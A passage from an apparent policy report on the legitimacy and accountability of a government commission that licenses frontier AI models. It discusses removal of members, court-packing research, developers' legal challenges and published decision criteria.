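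Good results are hard to observe in this field. If the commission blocks a model, nobody finds out whether it would have caused a disaster or harmlessly produced new medicines or software. For the first few years, people will therefore have to judge the commission largely by its procedure. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, argues that good procedure is indispensable but cannot replace the other two sources of legitimacy. A commission that held exemplary hearings would still have failed if it then approved a catastrophic model.

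### Why elected leaders should be able to replace members

The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Slaughter* took its main argument from James Madison, who spoke in 1789 of a "chain of dependence". Junior officials depend on their superiors, the most senior officials depend on the president, and the president depends on the voters. If the president cannot dismiss an official, that official uses public power without answering to anyone the voters can remove.

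Suppose a protected commission approves a model that later helps somebody start an epidemic, or blocks one that would have saved lives. The president can blame the commission, each member can blame the others, and voters cannot dismiss any of them. Alexander Hamilton warned that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility".

Chief Justice Roberts also doubted that protecting officials from the president frees them from politics, because they still need Congress for their budget and so pay more attention to it. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, wrote that insulating officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over their work. A senator elected by only one state could then have more influence over the commission than the president has, by chairing the relevant committee.

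Protecting members from removal also preserves the first appointers' choices. If the first members all come from the same few companies and laboratories and share a mistake, such as underrating manipulation or exaggerating the danger of open models, fixed terms let that mistake shape decisions for years. Voters could elect a government that promised a different policy and find that it could not change the most important decisions.

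This argument relies heavily on elections. Voters choose a president once every four years on dozens of issues, and few will vote mainly on who sits on an AI commission. They also cannot vote out a president who is barred from running again, as Trump is. The chain still gives voters some control, because a president usually cares about the party's future, but they have much less control over a single decision on a model than Madison's image suggests.

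### Why members need protection from elected leaders

The main argument for protection is that it makes a government's promises believable. Economists developed it to explain central banks. Most governments want low inflation in the long run, but each can gain from a brief boom before an election. Workers and companies expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets inflation without a lasting boom. A government can avoid this problem by giving control of interest rates to unelected officials.

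The political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended the argument to regulators. A government that delegates work only to save time should choose somebody who shares its views, but if it delegates to make a promise believable, it should choose somebody who can resist government pressure, because an official who always does what the government wants doesn't make the promise more believable. For AI, the promise might be that no model goes on sale until it passes certain tests. A developer will spend more on passing those tests if it expects the government to hold its rivals to them next year too.

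Research on central banks gives this argument some support. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth or unemployment. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied up to 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation only in the rich ones. In developing countries, how often the governor left office was a better guide to the bank's independence than the statute.

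These correlations do not prove that independence lowers inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial industry tend to have both low inflation and an independent central bank, because banks dislike inflation and lobby for independence. Cause and effect may also run the other way in developing countries, where high inflation may lead a government to dismiss the central bank governor.

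Short electoral horizons matter at least as much for AI. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth 10 units in the first year, followed by expected harm of 3 units a year for ten years. For the public, the total is

10 − (10 × 3) = −20.

A president who has two years left and counts only what happens before leaving office gets 10 − 3 = 7 and wants the model released. An equally self-interested commissioner with six years left gets 10 − (5 × 3) = −5 and votes against release. These numbers are invented, but they show how a longer term can change a decision even if the commissioner is no wiser or more honest than the president.

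A commission can reverse a wrongful block a month later, but it cannot undo a wrongful approval once the developer has published the weights. There is therefore more reason to protect members who vote to block than members who vote to approve. This argument has limits, because delaying a useful model can also do permanent harm.

Favouritism is also a danger. In *A President Unbound*, Chemerinsky (2026) cites Justice Sotomayor's warning in *Slaughter* that presidents could turn agencies against their enemies and use them to reward allies. Because there are so few frontier developers, a president could greatly help one company by delaying a rival's model for a few weeks.

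The comparison with central banks is weakest on goals. Statisticians measure inflation every month, and almost everybody wants it to be low. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, and people disagree about how much danger to accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software. Elected leaders should make that choice. Protecting members is therefore easier to defend when they apply a safety standard that the legislature has written than when they decide for themselves how much risk the country should take.

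### What happens when governments enlarge courts

Most research on how the public reacts to changes of membership concerns courts, which governments in several countries have enlarged to add friendly judges. The best experiments are in *Accountability for Court Packing*, by Nelson and Driscoll. In 2018 they asked a national sample of Americans about an imaginary senator who wanted to add 64 federal appeals judges and 189 trial judges. The sample was 1,000 people, according to Good Authority's *These two arguments make Americans less opposed to court packing*.

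All participants read about the same plan, but some read that legal experts from both parties saw it as a way to clear a backlog of cases, and others that the experts saw it as an attempt to fill the courts with like-minded judges. Participants then rated the senator and the plan, and said whether they would vote for the senator. Support was half a standard deviation lower when the plan had a political purpose. The senator's party also made a large difference. Support for a senator of the participant's own party who wanted to clear a backlog was higher than support for an opposing senator with a political aim by more than half the length of the scale. Two further surveys, of 2,500 and 1,500 people recruited online, gave consistent results.

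People who thought highly of the federal courts punished a senator from the other party more severely, but did not punish one from their own party. Surveys in Turkey, Hungary and Poland fit this pattern. After governments there weakened the courts, trust in the courts fell mainly among citizens whose politics were far from the government's.

The public is likely to protect an AI commission less than a court. Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts “different?”*, asked 1,586 Americans about a senator who wanted to strip either the Supreme Court or the Department of Education of its power over one issue in schools, or to rename a post office. On a scale from 0 to 1, support averaged 0.52 for renaming the post office. It was 0.07 lower for weakening the department and 0.13 lower for weakening the court, so the drop for the agency was about half the drop for the court. This ratio is only a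 rough guide to changes of membership, because the experiment covered a single issue and a loss of powers.

None of these experiments tested whether people would obey an enlarged court, and the evidence on that is indirect. In a national survey experiment, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005, *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*) found that people are more willing to accept a policy they dislike when it comes from an institution they consider legitimate. It is reasonable to infer that a court's rulings would lose some of that advantage if enlarging the court made it look political, but the size of the loss is unknown.

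Enlargement can also change how the existing members vote. In *Between Ideology, Strategy, and Polarization*, Aydin-Cakir studied 8,147 cases that the Turkish Constitutional Court decided between 2002 and 2024. Changes to the court brought in judges who sympathised with the government, but they also divided the court and made the government's determination clear to the other judges. She warns that it is hard to separate their effect from that of the political shifts that produced them. If this happened at an AI commission, a count of the new members would understate how much influence the president had gained.

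### Five questions to ask about a change

There are good arguments both for removing members and for protecting them, so a test based on only one side's arguments would not persuade people on the other. The five questions below are meant to work for people who disagree about how much independence a commission should have.

One test is whether the procedure existed before the dispute, since it is hard to design a rule to favour a particular model before anyone knows the model will exist. Aydin-Cakir (2023), in *The varying effect of court-curbing*, distinguishes formal changes to courts from informal ones, such as removing judges unilaterally in breach of the constitution, and argues that informal changes should anger the public more.

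One test of legitimacy is whether anyone has given a reason for the change that outsiders can check. Nelson and Driscoll's results show why a stated reason is not enough. An official who claims that a commission is overworked should publish the number of waiting cases and explain why more staff would not solve the problem.

One test of legitimacy is whether the change affects pending cases. A president can show good faith by letting existing members finish the cases they have begun. If that would take too long, the new members could take part only in cases that developers submit after their appointment.

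One way to judge a change of membership is to ask who benefits and whether they would accept the same change if their opponents made it. Someone always gains, so a benefit alone proves little. The change is more suspicious when the gain goes to one developer or would disappear if the change took effect after the next election.

Can anyone outside the appointing authority review the change of membership? The reviewer might be a court, a legislature or an inspector general, as long as it can see the evidence and does not owe its position to the person who made the change.

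In *“Good” Court-Packing?*, Daly (2022) uses an overlapping set of considerations for courts: the state of the country's democracy, the purpose of the reform, the alternatives, the process, and the risk that later governments will repeat it. He does not intend them as a rigid checklist, and the five questions should not be treated as one either. A change that decides the outcome of a pending case may be illegitimate even if it does well on the other four questions.

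### Three changes to the same commission

Consider a five-member commission that must approve every frontier model before release. One term ends each year, and the quorum is three.

| Question | Replacing members as their terms end | Removing two members who voted to block a model | Adding four seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the procedure exist before the dispute? | Yes | The removal power did; any custom against using it this way did too | The power to legislate did, but the new seats did not |
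| Is there a reason that outsiders can check? | The term has ended | Only if there is evidence of misconduct | Possibly, if the workload has grown |
| Does it leave pending cases alone? | Yes, if departing members finish them | No | Only if the law says so |
| Who benefits? | Each president in turn | The model's developer and anyone who wants it released | The president who fills the seats |
| Can anyone review it? | The Senate, through confirmation | Hardly anyone at federal level | The Senate, for the nominees; a later legislature, for the law |

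In the first case, a new government replaces members one at a time as their terms end. This is about as legitimate as a political change can be. The voters' choice affects the commission, but slowly enough that one election does not overturn every policy, and the next president will have the same opportunity. A nominee may still be a bad choice, and senators would have to judge that separately because the five questions test only the change itself. People who want quick accountability will object that an elected government has to wait more than two years for a majority. They have a point if the government campaigned on AI policy and won.

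In the second case, the commission votes three to two to block a model. The developer makes some changes and applies again. Before the second vote, the president dismisses two of the three members who voted against release. The remaining three are just enough for a quorum. If the rules require only a majority of those present, they can approve the model by two votes to one, and the president doesn't need to appoint anybody to get that result.

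The best defence of dismissing the two members is that they were wrong and people were suffering for it. Perhaps hospitals needed the model to stop an attack on their networks, and the president had promised to release it. But a president who is sure of this can ask Congress for the power to overrule the commission openly, with a signed explanation and an expiry date. An open override suits the argument about responsibility better because voters can see that the president made the decision, whereas after a dismissal the president can still claim that the commission approved the model.

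The judgement would be different if investigators found that the two members had taken money from a rival developer. They should then stay out of the case immediately, and the president should remove them after a hearing, but replacements chosen by someone without a stake in the model should cast the deciding votes. By the same reasoning, a president who wants a halt should not be able to get one by dismissing members who voted to approve.

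In the third case, the legislature adds four seats, and the president fills them all with allies. One sympathiser among the original five members then gives the president's side five votes out of nine. This takes only as long as the Senate needs to confirm four people.

Adding seats has a better claim to input legitimacy than dismissing members, because elected legislators debate it in public and vote on it. It can also be justified, for example when the number of models is growing or no members understand biology. The legislature can show that these are its real reasons by opening two of the four seats only after the next presidential election and keeping all new members out of pending cases. If its leaders refuse both conditions, they probably care more about changing how the body votes than about its workload.

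Some people defend adding seats even without such reasons, if they believe opponents already control the body unfairly. In July the Cato Institute (2026) replied to a writer who wanted to add four justices to the US Supreme Court. The writer conceded that this would do harm but thought it necessary to avoid something worse. Both sides of the AI debate could use that argument, one claiming that industry had captured the commission and the other that alarmists had.

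### Whether a later government may undo a takeover

The hardest disagreement is over what to do after a change that fails the test. Suppose one president dismisses three members and replaces them with allies, and the next president is from the other party. If the new president leaves the allies in place, the takeover has worked. If the new president dismisses them, both parties have now removed members this way, and the commission's membership may change after every election.

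Daly's account of Argentina shows how a justified change of membership can set a precedent for abuse. When military rule ended in 1983, President Raúl Alfonsín replaced the Supreme Court that the dictatorship had left behind. Daly considers this justified because a democracy could hardly keep the dictatorship's court. In 1990 a later president, Carlos Menem, enlarged the court from five judges to nine and filled the new seats with supporters. Daly adds that Menem might have done so without that precedent, since Argentine governments had purged the court repeatedly since 1946.

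Turkey's experience shows the danger of judging a change of membership too early. Constitutional changes approved in 2010 enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 permanent and four substitute judges to 17 permanent judges. The larger court at first defended citizens' rights well, and in 2014 it overturned government bans on Twitter and YouTube. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government then became more authoritarian, and after the failed coup of 2016 the court approved the removal of two of its own members. Daly does not think the enlargement was the main cause. A well-designed membership could not keep the court independent once the government had weakened almost every other check on its power.

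The next president could offer an AI commission's dismissed members their seats back for the rest of their terms. That would undo the takeover without giving the president new allies, but it works only if the terms have not expired and the members are willing to return. Otherwise, the choice between dismissals and waiting depends on whether one puts more weight on stopping the first offender or on avoiding endless retaliation. The evidence from courts does not settle that choice.

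### How the public may see earlier vetoes and approvals

A takeover can also change what people think of decisions the commission has already made. The closest evidence comes from *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, a book by Driscoll, Nelson and Jay Krehbiel. They described their experiments to Grossmann (2025) in the interview *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*. Participants in the United States, Germany, Poland and Hungary read about a leader who pressed ahead with a legally doubtful pandemic measure, such as releasing a vaccine before it had finished the approval process. The researchers randomly varied whether a court had upheld the measure or struck it down.

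In the United States and Germany, a court ruling against the measure reduced support for it. In Poland and Hungary, where people had little trust in the courts' independence, support was the same whichever way the court ruled. According to Penn State's *Professor’s new book examines public perceptions of independent courts*, a favourable ruling did not meaningfully raise support for controversial policies. The effects were modest where they appeared, and these countries differ in many ways besides their courts.

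If the public treats an AI commission in the same way, people will give its vetoes more weight than its approvals while they trust it, and give little weight to either after a takeover. A new veto may look like a favour to a rival company. People may also come to doubt older decisions. If the old members blocked a model and the new ones approve it a month later on the same test results, people have good reason to think the decision depends on who is voting. Some will then conclude that this was always so and dismiss the original veto as politics, while others will trust that veto more and ignore the new approval.

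The commission can limit this damage if, before any takeover, it publishes its reasons, the votes and as much of the test evidence as security allows. Outsiders could then judge an old decision on its merits, whatever they thought of the current members. New members who wanted to reverse it would have to explain what had changed in the model or the evidence. Developers also have an interest in this, because hospitals, insurers and foreign governments may give little weight to an approval that a company got by having two members dismissed.

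## Contesting an appointment, a removal or a decision

Published reasons let outsiders judge a decision, but anyone who wants to reverse it usually has to go to court. A member who loses their seat can sue immediately, as can a developer the body votes against. Members of the public can rarely sue, although a dangerous release may harm them most.

### A dismissed member's right to a hearing

Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because Trump had not let her answer the mortgage allegations properly. His lawyers had argued that his social media post demanding her resignation gave her notice and a chance to respond. In *Trump v. Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that before making a final decision, Trump had to explain the evidence to her, give her a way to respond and set a deadline for her response. He does not have to meet her, and an exchange of documents may be enough.

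The majority took this rule from cases decided in 1901 and 1903. It covers officers who serve a fixed term and can be removed only for cause. An officer whom the president can remove at will has no right to a hearing, even if the statute sets a term of 14 years. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably remove most federal commissioners at will, so members of an AI licensing commission could expect no hearing. Members of a protected advisory panel could claim one, and so could members of a state commission if state law protects them.

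A right to a hearing delays a dismissal but may not prevent it. The Court noted that Trump was free to try again to dismiss Cook, and he has. On 7 October he ordered a closed hearing of no more than four hours before a White House committee, according to *Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026). It has been postponed to 14 December. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists the three committee members, all administration officials, including Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser. The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor*, an opinion piece hostile to Trump, points out that Hassett had already said there was cause to dismiss her. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased".

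The Court did not specify who must conduct the hearing, so this committee may be enough. But Cook can still ask a court to decide whether there was good cause, and a judge may give little weight to findings from a panel that had already made up its mind. A law that can validly protect members of an AI body should avoid this dispute by naming who hears the charges, perhaps a retired judge chosen by lot.

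### Reinstatement or back pay

The Trump administration has argued that courts cannot reinstate a dismissed official and can at most award lost salary. It made the same argument in *Slaughter*, but the Court found that dismissal lawful and so did not need to decide what remedy an unlawfully dismissed commissioner could get.

In *Cook*, the majority rejected the argument as it applies while a lawsuit is under way. Historically, the courts that issued injunctions could not finally decide who held an office, but they could protect the person occupying it until another court decided the question through *quo warranto* (a proceeding that tests somebody's right to an office) or *mandamus* (an order to an official to carry out a legal duty). Justice Thomas would have made Cook wait until the case ended and then perhaps collect back pay.

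A member must still show a strong case to stay in office during the lawsuit, and results have varied. The Congressional Research Service contrasts Cook with Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, whom the Supreme Court kept out of their seats in 2025. The justices thought the government risked more harm from a removed officer using executive power than the officer did from being kept out. But they let Shira Perlmutter remain head of the Copyright Office while she sued. In *Cook*, Justice Jackson saw no real injury to the government from leaving a governor in place. Justice Barrett thought blocking a removal was serious enough to count as irreparable harm (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

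These interim rulings would matter more for an AI body than the final judgment, because the vote that prompted the dismissal might take place within weeks. Back pay would compensate the member but would not change that vote. A long case is also hard on someone without a salary. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Alvaro Bedoya joined Slaughter's lawsuit but then formally resigned from the FTC, and that the judge dismissed his claim as moot. Where a legislature can protect members, it could require that dismissed members be paid until the first court ruling.

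### A developer that objects to who decided

In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court gave Raymond Lucia a new hearing because SEC staff had chosen the in-house judge who decided his case, when the Constitution required the commissioners to make the appointment themselves. The judge had fined Lucia $300,000 and barred him from the investment business for life. Lucia had to raise the objection in time, but he did not have to show that the judge was biased or that a properly appointed one would have decided differently.

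Someone other than the original judge also had to hold the new hearing, even though the SEC had by then ratified its judges' appointments. The Court doubted that a judge who had already decided the case could consider it as if for the first time. It added in a footnote that if the defect lay with the commission itself and nobody could replace it, a "rule of necessity" would presumably let the same commission hear the case again. A small AI commission with no reserve members might have to rely on that exception.

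A properly appointed member may still have prejudged a case. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit cancelled an FTC order against Cinderella, a chain of finishing schools, because the commission's chairman had given a speech that seemed to refer to the pending case. The court asked whether a disinterested observer might conclude that he had judged the facts in advance. It did not matter whether the commission had needed his vote.

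General opinions are much less likely to disqualify a member. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), the Supreme Court let commissioners hear a case about a pricing system although the FTC had already told Congress and the president that it considered such systems illegal. By that standard, a researcher who had written that frontier models were becoming too dangerous could probably vote on a model's application, but probably not after posting, while the application was pending, that this particular model must never be released. New members who have spent years arguing about AI online would need clear advice on the difference.

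### A developer that objects to the removal rule

A developer has a much weaker case if the members were properly appointed but had unlawful protection from removal. *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) concerned the agency that controls the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders wanted to undo an agreement that had sent more than $100 billion of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Supreme Court agreed that the law gave the agency's director unlawful protection but refused to treat the director's actions as void. The shareholders had to show that the protection had harmed them.

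The Court said there could be harm if, for example, a president had tried to dismiss a director but a court had blocked it for lack of cause, or if a president had said publicly that only the statute prevented a dismissal. Trump later wrote in a letter that he would have fired one director and privatised the companies, but lower courts still ruled against the shareholders.

Paul, Weiss, a law firm, expects companies to challenge past decisions by independent agencies because *Slaughter* did not settle whether those decisions stand. Most of these challenges should fail under *Collins*. If an AI commission blocked a developer's model, the developer would need evidence that the president wanted to dismiss members who voted to block it but did not because the law protected them from removal. The best evidence would be the president's public complaints about being unable to fire them.

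### Suing before the body has decided

Until *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), companies had to wait for an agency's final order before they could bring most of these claims. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had bought a rival, and the FTC challenged the purchase. Axon sued in federal court, arguing among other things that the FTC's in-house judges had unlawful protection from removal. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the federal court could hear the claim immediately. It reasoned that going through an unlawful proceeding would itself injure Axon, and that a later appeal could not undo that injury.

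The justices did not decide whether the FTC's structure was lawful. To stop the agency, a company that sues early also needs an injunction, and federal appeals courts disagree about when to grant one. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, refused one to Leachco, a maker of infant pillows, because it did not consider going through the proceeding irreparable harm. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view and upheld orders halting labour board cases against SpaceX and two other companies. A developer with operations in Texas would have good reason to sue there.

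*Slaughter* has already ended most commissioners' protection from removal, so such lawsuits will probably focus on in-house judges, whose protection the Court left undecided. An AI commission could avoid many of these lawsuits by having its members hear cases themselves.

### Iceland and the tainted judgment

European human rights law gives more weight to how serious the irregularity was. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered appointments to Iceland's new Court of Appeal. An expert committee had ranked the candidates for 15 seats, but the justice minister replaced four of its top 15 with lower-ranked candidates, without adequate reasons. Parliament then approved the list in a single vote, although the law required a separate vote on each candidate. One of the four lower-ranked appointees sat on the panel that upheld Ástráðsson's conviction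 for driving offences.

The Court asked three things:

- Was there an obvious breach of national law?
- Did it affect a fundamental rule of the appointment procedure, such as one that protects judges from the government's influence?
- Had the national courts reviewed the breach effectively and provided a remedy?

Iceland's Supreme Court had acknowledged the breaches but let the conviction stand. The European judges unanimously found that Ástráðsson had not had a "tribunal established by law". Nobody had to prove that the judge was biased or had changed the outcome.

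Ástráðsson was awarded only his legal costs, and the ruling did not oblige Iceland to reopen every case the four judges had heard. The Court also said that the older an appointment is, the stronger the argument for letting it stand. A European AI regulator could face a similar claim if it acted as a tribunal when it refused a licence. A government could largely avoid the problem by letting an ordinary court with full powers rehear the case.

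### What the public and competitors can do

An American who challenges an approval in federal court must have standing, which means that the decision caused them a concrete injury the court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the drug regulator's decisions to relax its rules on mifepristone. They did not prescribe the drug, and the Supreme Court unanimously found their fears about its consequences too remote to give them standing. People who feared that a newly approved AI model could help terrorists would have a similar problem, because everyone shares the danger and it depends on what strangers do with the model.

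Challenging an appointment is no easier. When a lawyer contested Hugo Black's appointment to the Supreme Court in 1937, the justices dismissed the case because the lawyer had only the same interest as every other citizen. Congress cannot let everyone sue, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs in federal court to show a personal injury. States can let more people sue in their own courts.

Customers and rivals have a better chance. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order against Anthropic's models, could point to the access its developers had lost. A rival can claim lost sales, and in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers* (1940) the Supreme Court let a radio station contest a competitor's licence on that basis. So the only party challenging an approval in court may be a company that cares more about market share than about danger.

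Anyone can file a freedom-of-information request for a federal agency's records, and sue if the agency refuses, without showing an injury. Appointment papers, ethics waivers and calendars can show that the wrong official signed an appointment or that a member met a developer before a vote. Agencies can withhold trade secrets and much internal advice, and the law does not cover the president's closest advisers. If model testers send their findings only to those advisers, outsiders may be unable to get the findings.

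Officials can investigate complaints without a lawsuit. In Britain, the Commissioner for Public Appointments oversees how ministers fill many public posts. In 2023 an inquiry for the commissioner found that Richard Sharp had broken the rules when he sought to chair the BBC by not fully disclosing his part in arranging a loan for Boris Johnson, then prime minister. The commissioner could not remove Sharp, but he resigned the day the report came out. An attorney general may have stronger powers, as OpenAI's restructuring showed. In California, a complaint to the attorney general can lead to a *quo warranto* lawsuit, which decides who holds the seat. A private person generally needs the attorney general's permission to bring one.

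### A three-to-two refusal with one invalid vote

Suppose every frontier model needs approval from a five-member federal commission, and the commission refuses one by three votes to two. The commerce secretary appointed one of the three members who voted to refuse without a Senate vote, although the law treats members as principal officers. The developer objected before the commission voted and now sues.

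| Basis of the challenge | What the developer must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid appointment (*Lucia*) | The defect, and an objection made in time | The court cancels the refusal and orders a new decision without that member |
| Unlawful removal rule (*Collins*) | That the rule caused the refusal | The refusal probably stands |
| Prejudgment (*Cinderella*) | That a member seemed to have judged the facts in advance | A new decision without that member |
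| Early lawsuit (*Axon*) | A constitutional objection to the proceeding itself | The court can hear the claim before the vote, but need not halt the vote |
| *Ástráðsson*, if a European state had refused the licence | A serious breach of a key appointment rule that national courts failed to remedy | A finding against the state; national law decides whether to reopen the case |

If an ineligible member casts the deciding vote, a court would probably order a fresh vote rather than subtract the invalid one and leave a tie. The ineligible member may have influenced the others during their discussions. In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), the Supreme Court cancelled a unanimous ruling by three appeals judges because one was not eligible to sit, even though the other two agreed and made up a quorum.

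Cancelling a refusal does not grant a licence, so the model stays off the market while the commission decides again. It also stays off the market if the four valid members split two to two, and the president's choice of a fifth member could then decide the case. The president could use that choice to help or harm one developer, even if the original mistake was innocent.

The result changes if the law lets developers release a model unless the commission objects within 30 days. The developer can then argue that an invalid objection never counted, so the 30 days have passed and it may release the model immediately. If the law instead lets developers sell models until the commission orders them to stop, cancelling the order allows this model back on sale, and the four members would need three votes to stop it again.

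Now suppose the commission approved the model by three votes to two, with the invalidly appointed member in the majority. The developer has no reason to challenge the approval, and worried citizens probably lack standing to sue. Unless a competitor sues, the approval may remain in force. Challenges to membership are therefore more likely to overturn vetoes than approvals, although wrongful approvals are harder to undo.

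### Stopping developers from using lawsuits to delay

Axon's case shows how long a challenge can take. The FTC began its proceeding in January 2020, and the courts put the hearing on hold while Axon appealed. The FTC dropped the case in October 2023. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time.

Lawsuits brought to cause delay are mainly a danger to oversight bodies that can only suspend models already on sale. Suppose a model earns $100 million a month and its developer expects to replace it in nine months. If the model stays on sale until the commission orders a stop, a lawsuit that freezes the proceeding for those nine months is worth $900 million to the developer, less legal costs, even if the developer eventually loses. If the model needs approval before it can be sold, each month of delay costs the developer $100 million, so it will want a quick decision.

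Ratification is the quickest repair for a defective vote. In 1993 the D.C. Circuit found the Federal Election Commission unlawfully constituted because two officials of Congress were non-voting members. The commission removed them, reconsidered its pending cases and voted to continue those cases. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the same court accepted the new vote, although it recognised that the members might simply have endorsed their earlier decision. *Lucia* suggests that properly appointed members of an AI commission should read the evidence and vote on the model again, even if a member's defective appointment has since been confirmed.

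The Senate could confirm two substitute members along with the first members, and a draw could decide which of them replaces a member who is disqualified. The other members should rule on disputed recusals within perhaps ten days, so that a developer could not stall a case by accusing one member after another. Two dissenting members could also have the right to demand a new vote with a substitute whenever there was serious doubt about an appointment. This would allow the body to correct invalid approvals that nobody can challenge in court.

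A severability clause tells courts to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down one part. The Supreme Court usually does this with removal rules anyway, so the clause helps only a little. Congress could also provide that a minor defect in one appointment does not cancel a vote that would have passed without that member. Such a rule could work for breaches of the statute, such as a missed deadline for announcing a nominee. It probably could not save a decision when the appointment violated the Constitution.

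The law also needs to provide for an interim order for the period between a cancelled veto and a new vote. It could let a properly appointed official keep the model on hold for 60 days, based on the existing test results. A new order from an official whose authority is undisputed is safer than trying to keep the invalid veto in force, though courts have sometimes allowed that. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court left the election commission's past acts in force and gave Congress 30 days to fix the appointments.

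Finally, Congress could send all challenges to membership to one appeals court and require developers to raise them within 30 days of applying, or of discovering a defect they could not have known about earlier. In *Axon*, the Supreme Court interpreted statutes that did not expressly deal with such claims, so Congress could probably write a clearer rule. It would have to give developers a real chance to be heard before the commission's order became final. Disputes about whether the model is dangerous could follow a separate timetable, so that an argument over one member's appointment would not delay the review of the test results.

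## Holding the body to account for its decisions

A properly appointed body can still make bad decisions. Its members should have to explain their decisions, and someone should be able to correct the bad ones. But anyone who can punish members for one decision can influence the next, so every accountability tool can also be used to control the body. This danger is smaller when members answer for their methods and their record over many cases, and when few people can reverse a single decision.

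### Published criteria

Nobody can judge a decision without knowing what the members were supposed to decide. In 2026, for example, US officials kept the criteria in the government's testing framework secret. On 3 August, after the administration had forced Anthropic's models off the market and slowed the release of OpenAI's, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials. They asked what standards make a model a national security risk, who applies them and under what law. They also asked how officials tell an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards) from an ability too dangerous to release, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

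The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected that developers and customers who cannot predict a restriction will plan around it, perhaps by switching to Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though investors may have had other reasons to buy. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. Two months after that deadline, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

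A company has less need of an appeal if it can refuse a test, and officials could reply that the framework is voluntary. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. But the June order was compulsory, and nobody outside the government knows whether a poor test result could lead to another compulsory order.

A better argument for some secrecy is that developers could train their models to pass a published test. The body can avoid this by publishing the standard and keeping the test questions secret, as examiners do. The standard should describe the harm the body wants to prevent, how likely it must be, and what evidence counts.

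The bills in Congress set standards for decisions that are only partly clear. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The model must threaten harm large enough to meet the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, and must do so by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. But the bill defines "imminent" only as "present or impending" and gives no minimum probability, so two secretaries could reach opposite decisions on the same test results.

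If the secretary has published testing methods, the secretary must also apply them before making a formal finding. A secretary could avoid this requirement by never publishing any. Congress could prevent that by setting a deadline for publication.

Precise criteria can fail to cover the incident that prompted them. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach of Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill may not have covered it.

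Whoever writes the criteria can abuse them, for example by changing them to catch one company's model while its application is pending. New criteria should therefore apply only to models that developers submit later. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits changes to the thresholds that determine which companies it covers. A change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. The draft SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. For more than a year, the secretary could probably halt models without the bill's safety standards in force.

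### Written reasons

Written reasons commit members to an explanation that others can test. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have upheld an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with new ones.

Anthropic's complaint about the vague June letter shows why decisions need to be explained. LawAI, a legal research group, also criticised the government for using ad hoc powers without due process for the company, even if the decision itself was right. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order would have to include the facts behind it, the main reasons, the conditions for lifting it and any changes to the model that would remove the danger.

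The secretary has a lot to explain after suspending a model, but the bill does not require reasons for doing nothing. A licensed auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary, but the secretary doesn't have to reply. The secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress must list every order issued, renewed, lifted or lapsed, but need not list warnings that led to no order. Congress could correct this by requiring a short written answer to every warning.

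The same problem could arise under the approval procedure in the MONITOR Act. If the regulator had to give reasons only when it refused approval, approving would always be less work. Targeted News Service reports that Senator Schiff, one of the letter's five signatories, introduced the bill on 3 December.

A superior who can edit the reasons for a decision can change what it means without changing the vote. Members should therefore sign their own reasons, publish their dissents and put any comments from a department or the White House on the record. Developers can also misuse the requirement to answer objections by submitting hundreds of them and then suing because the body failed to answer one. Requiring members to answer only objections that could change the result would limit this.

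### Findings too dangerous to publish

Some findings would help an attacker if published. If testers find that a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, a full account of how they got it to do so should stay secret. The body can still publish a summary with its conclusion and the type of test, give the developer a fuller version, and send the complete findings to a court and to legislators with security clearance.

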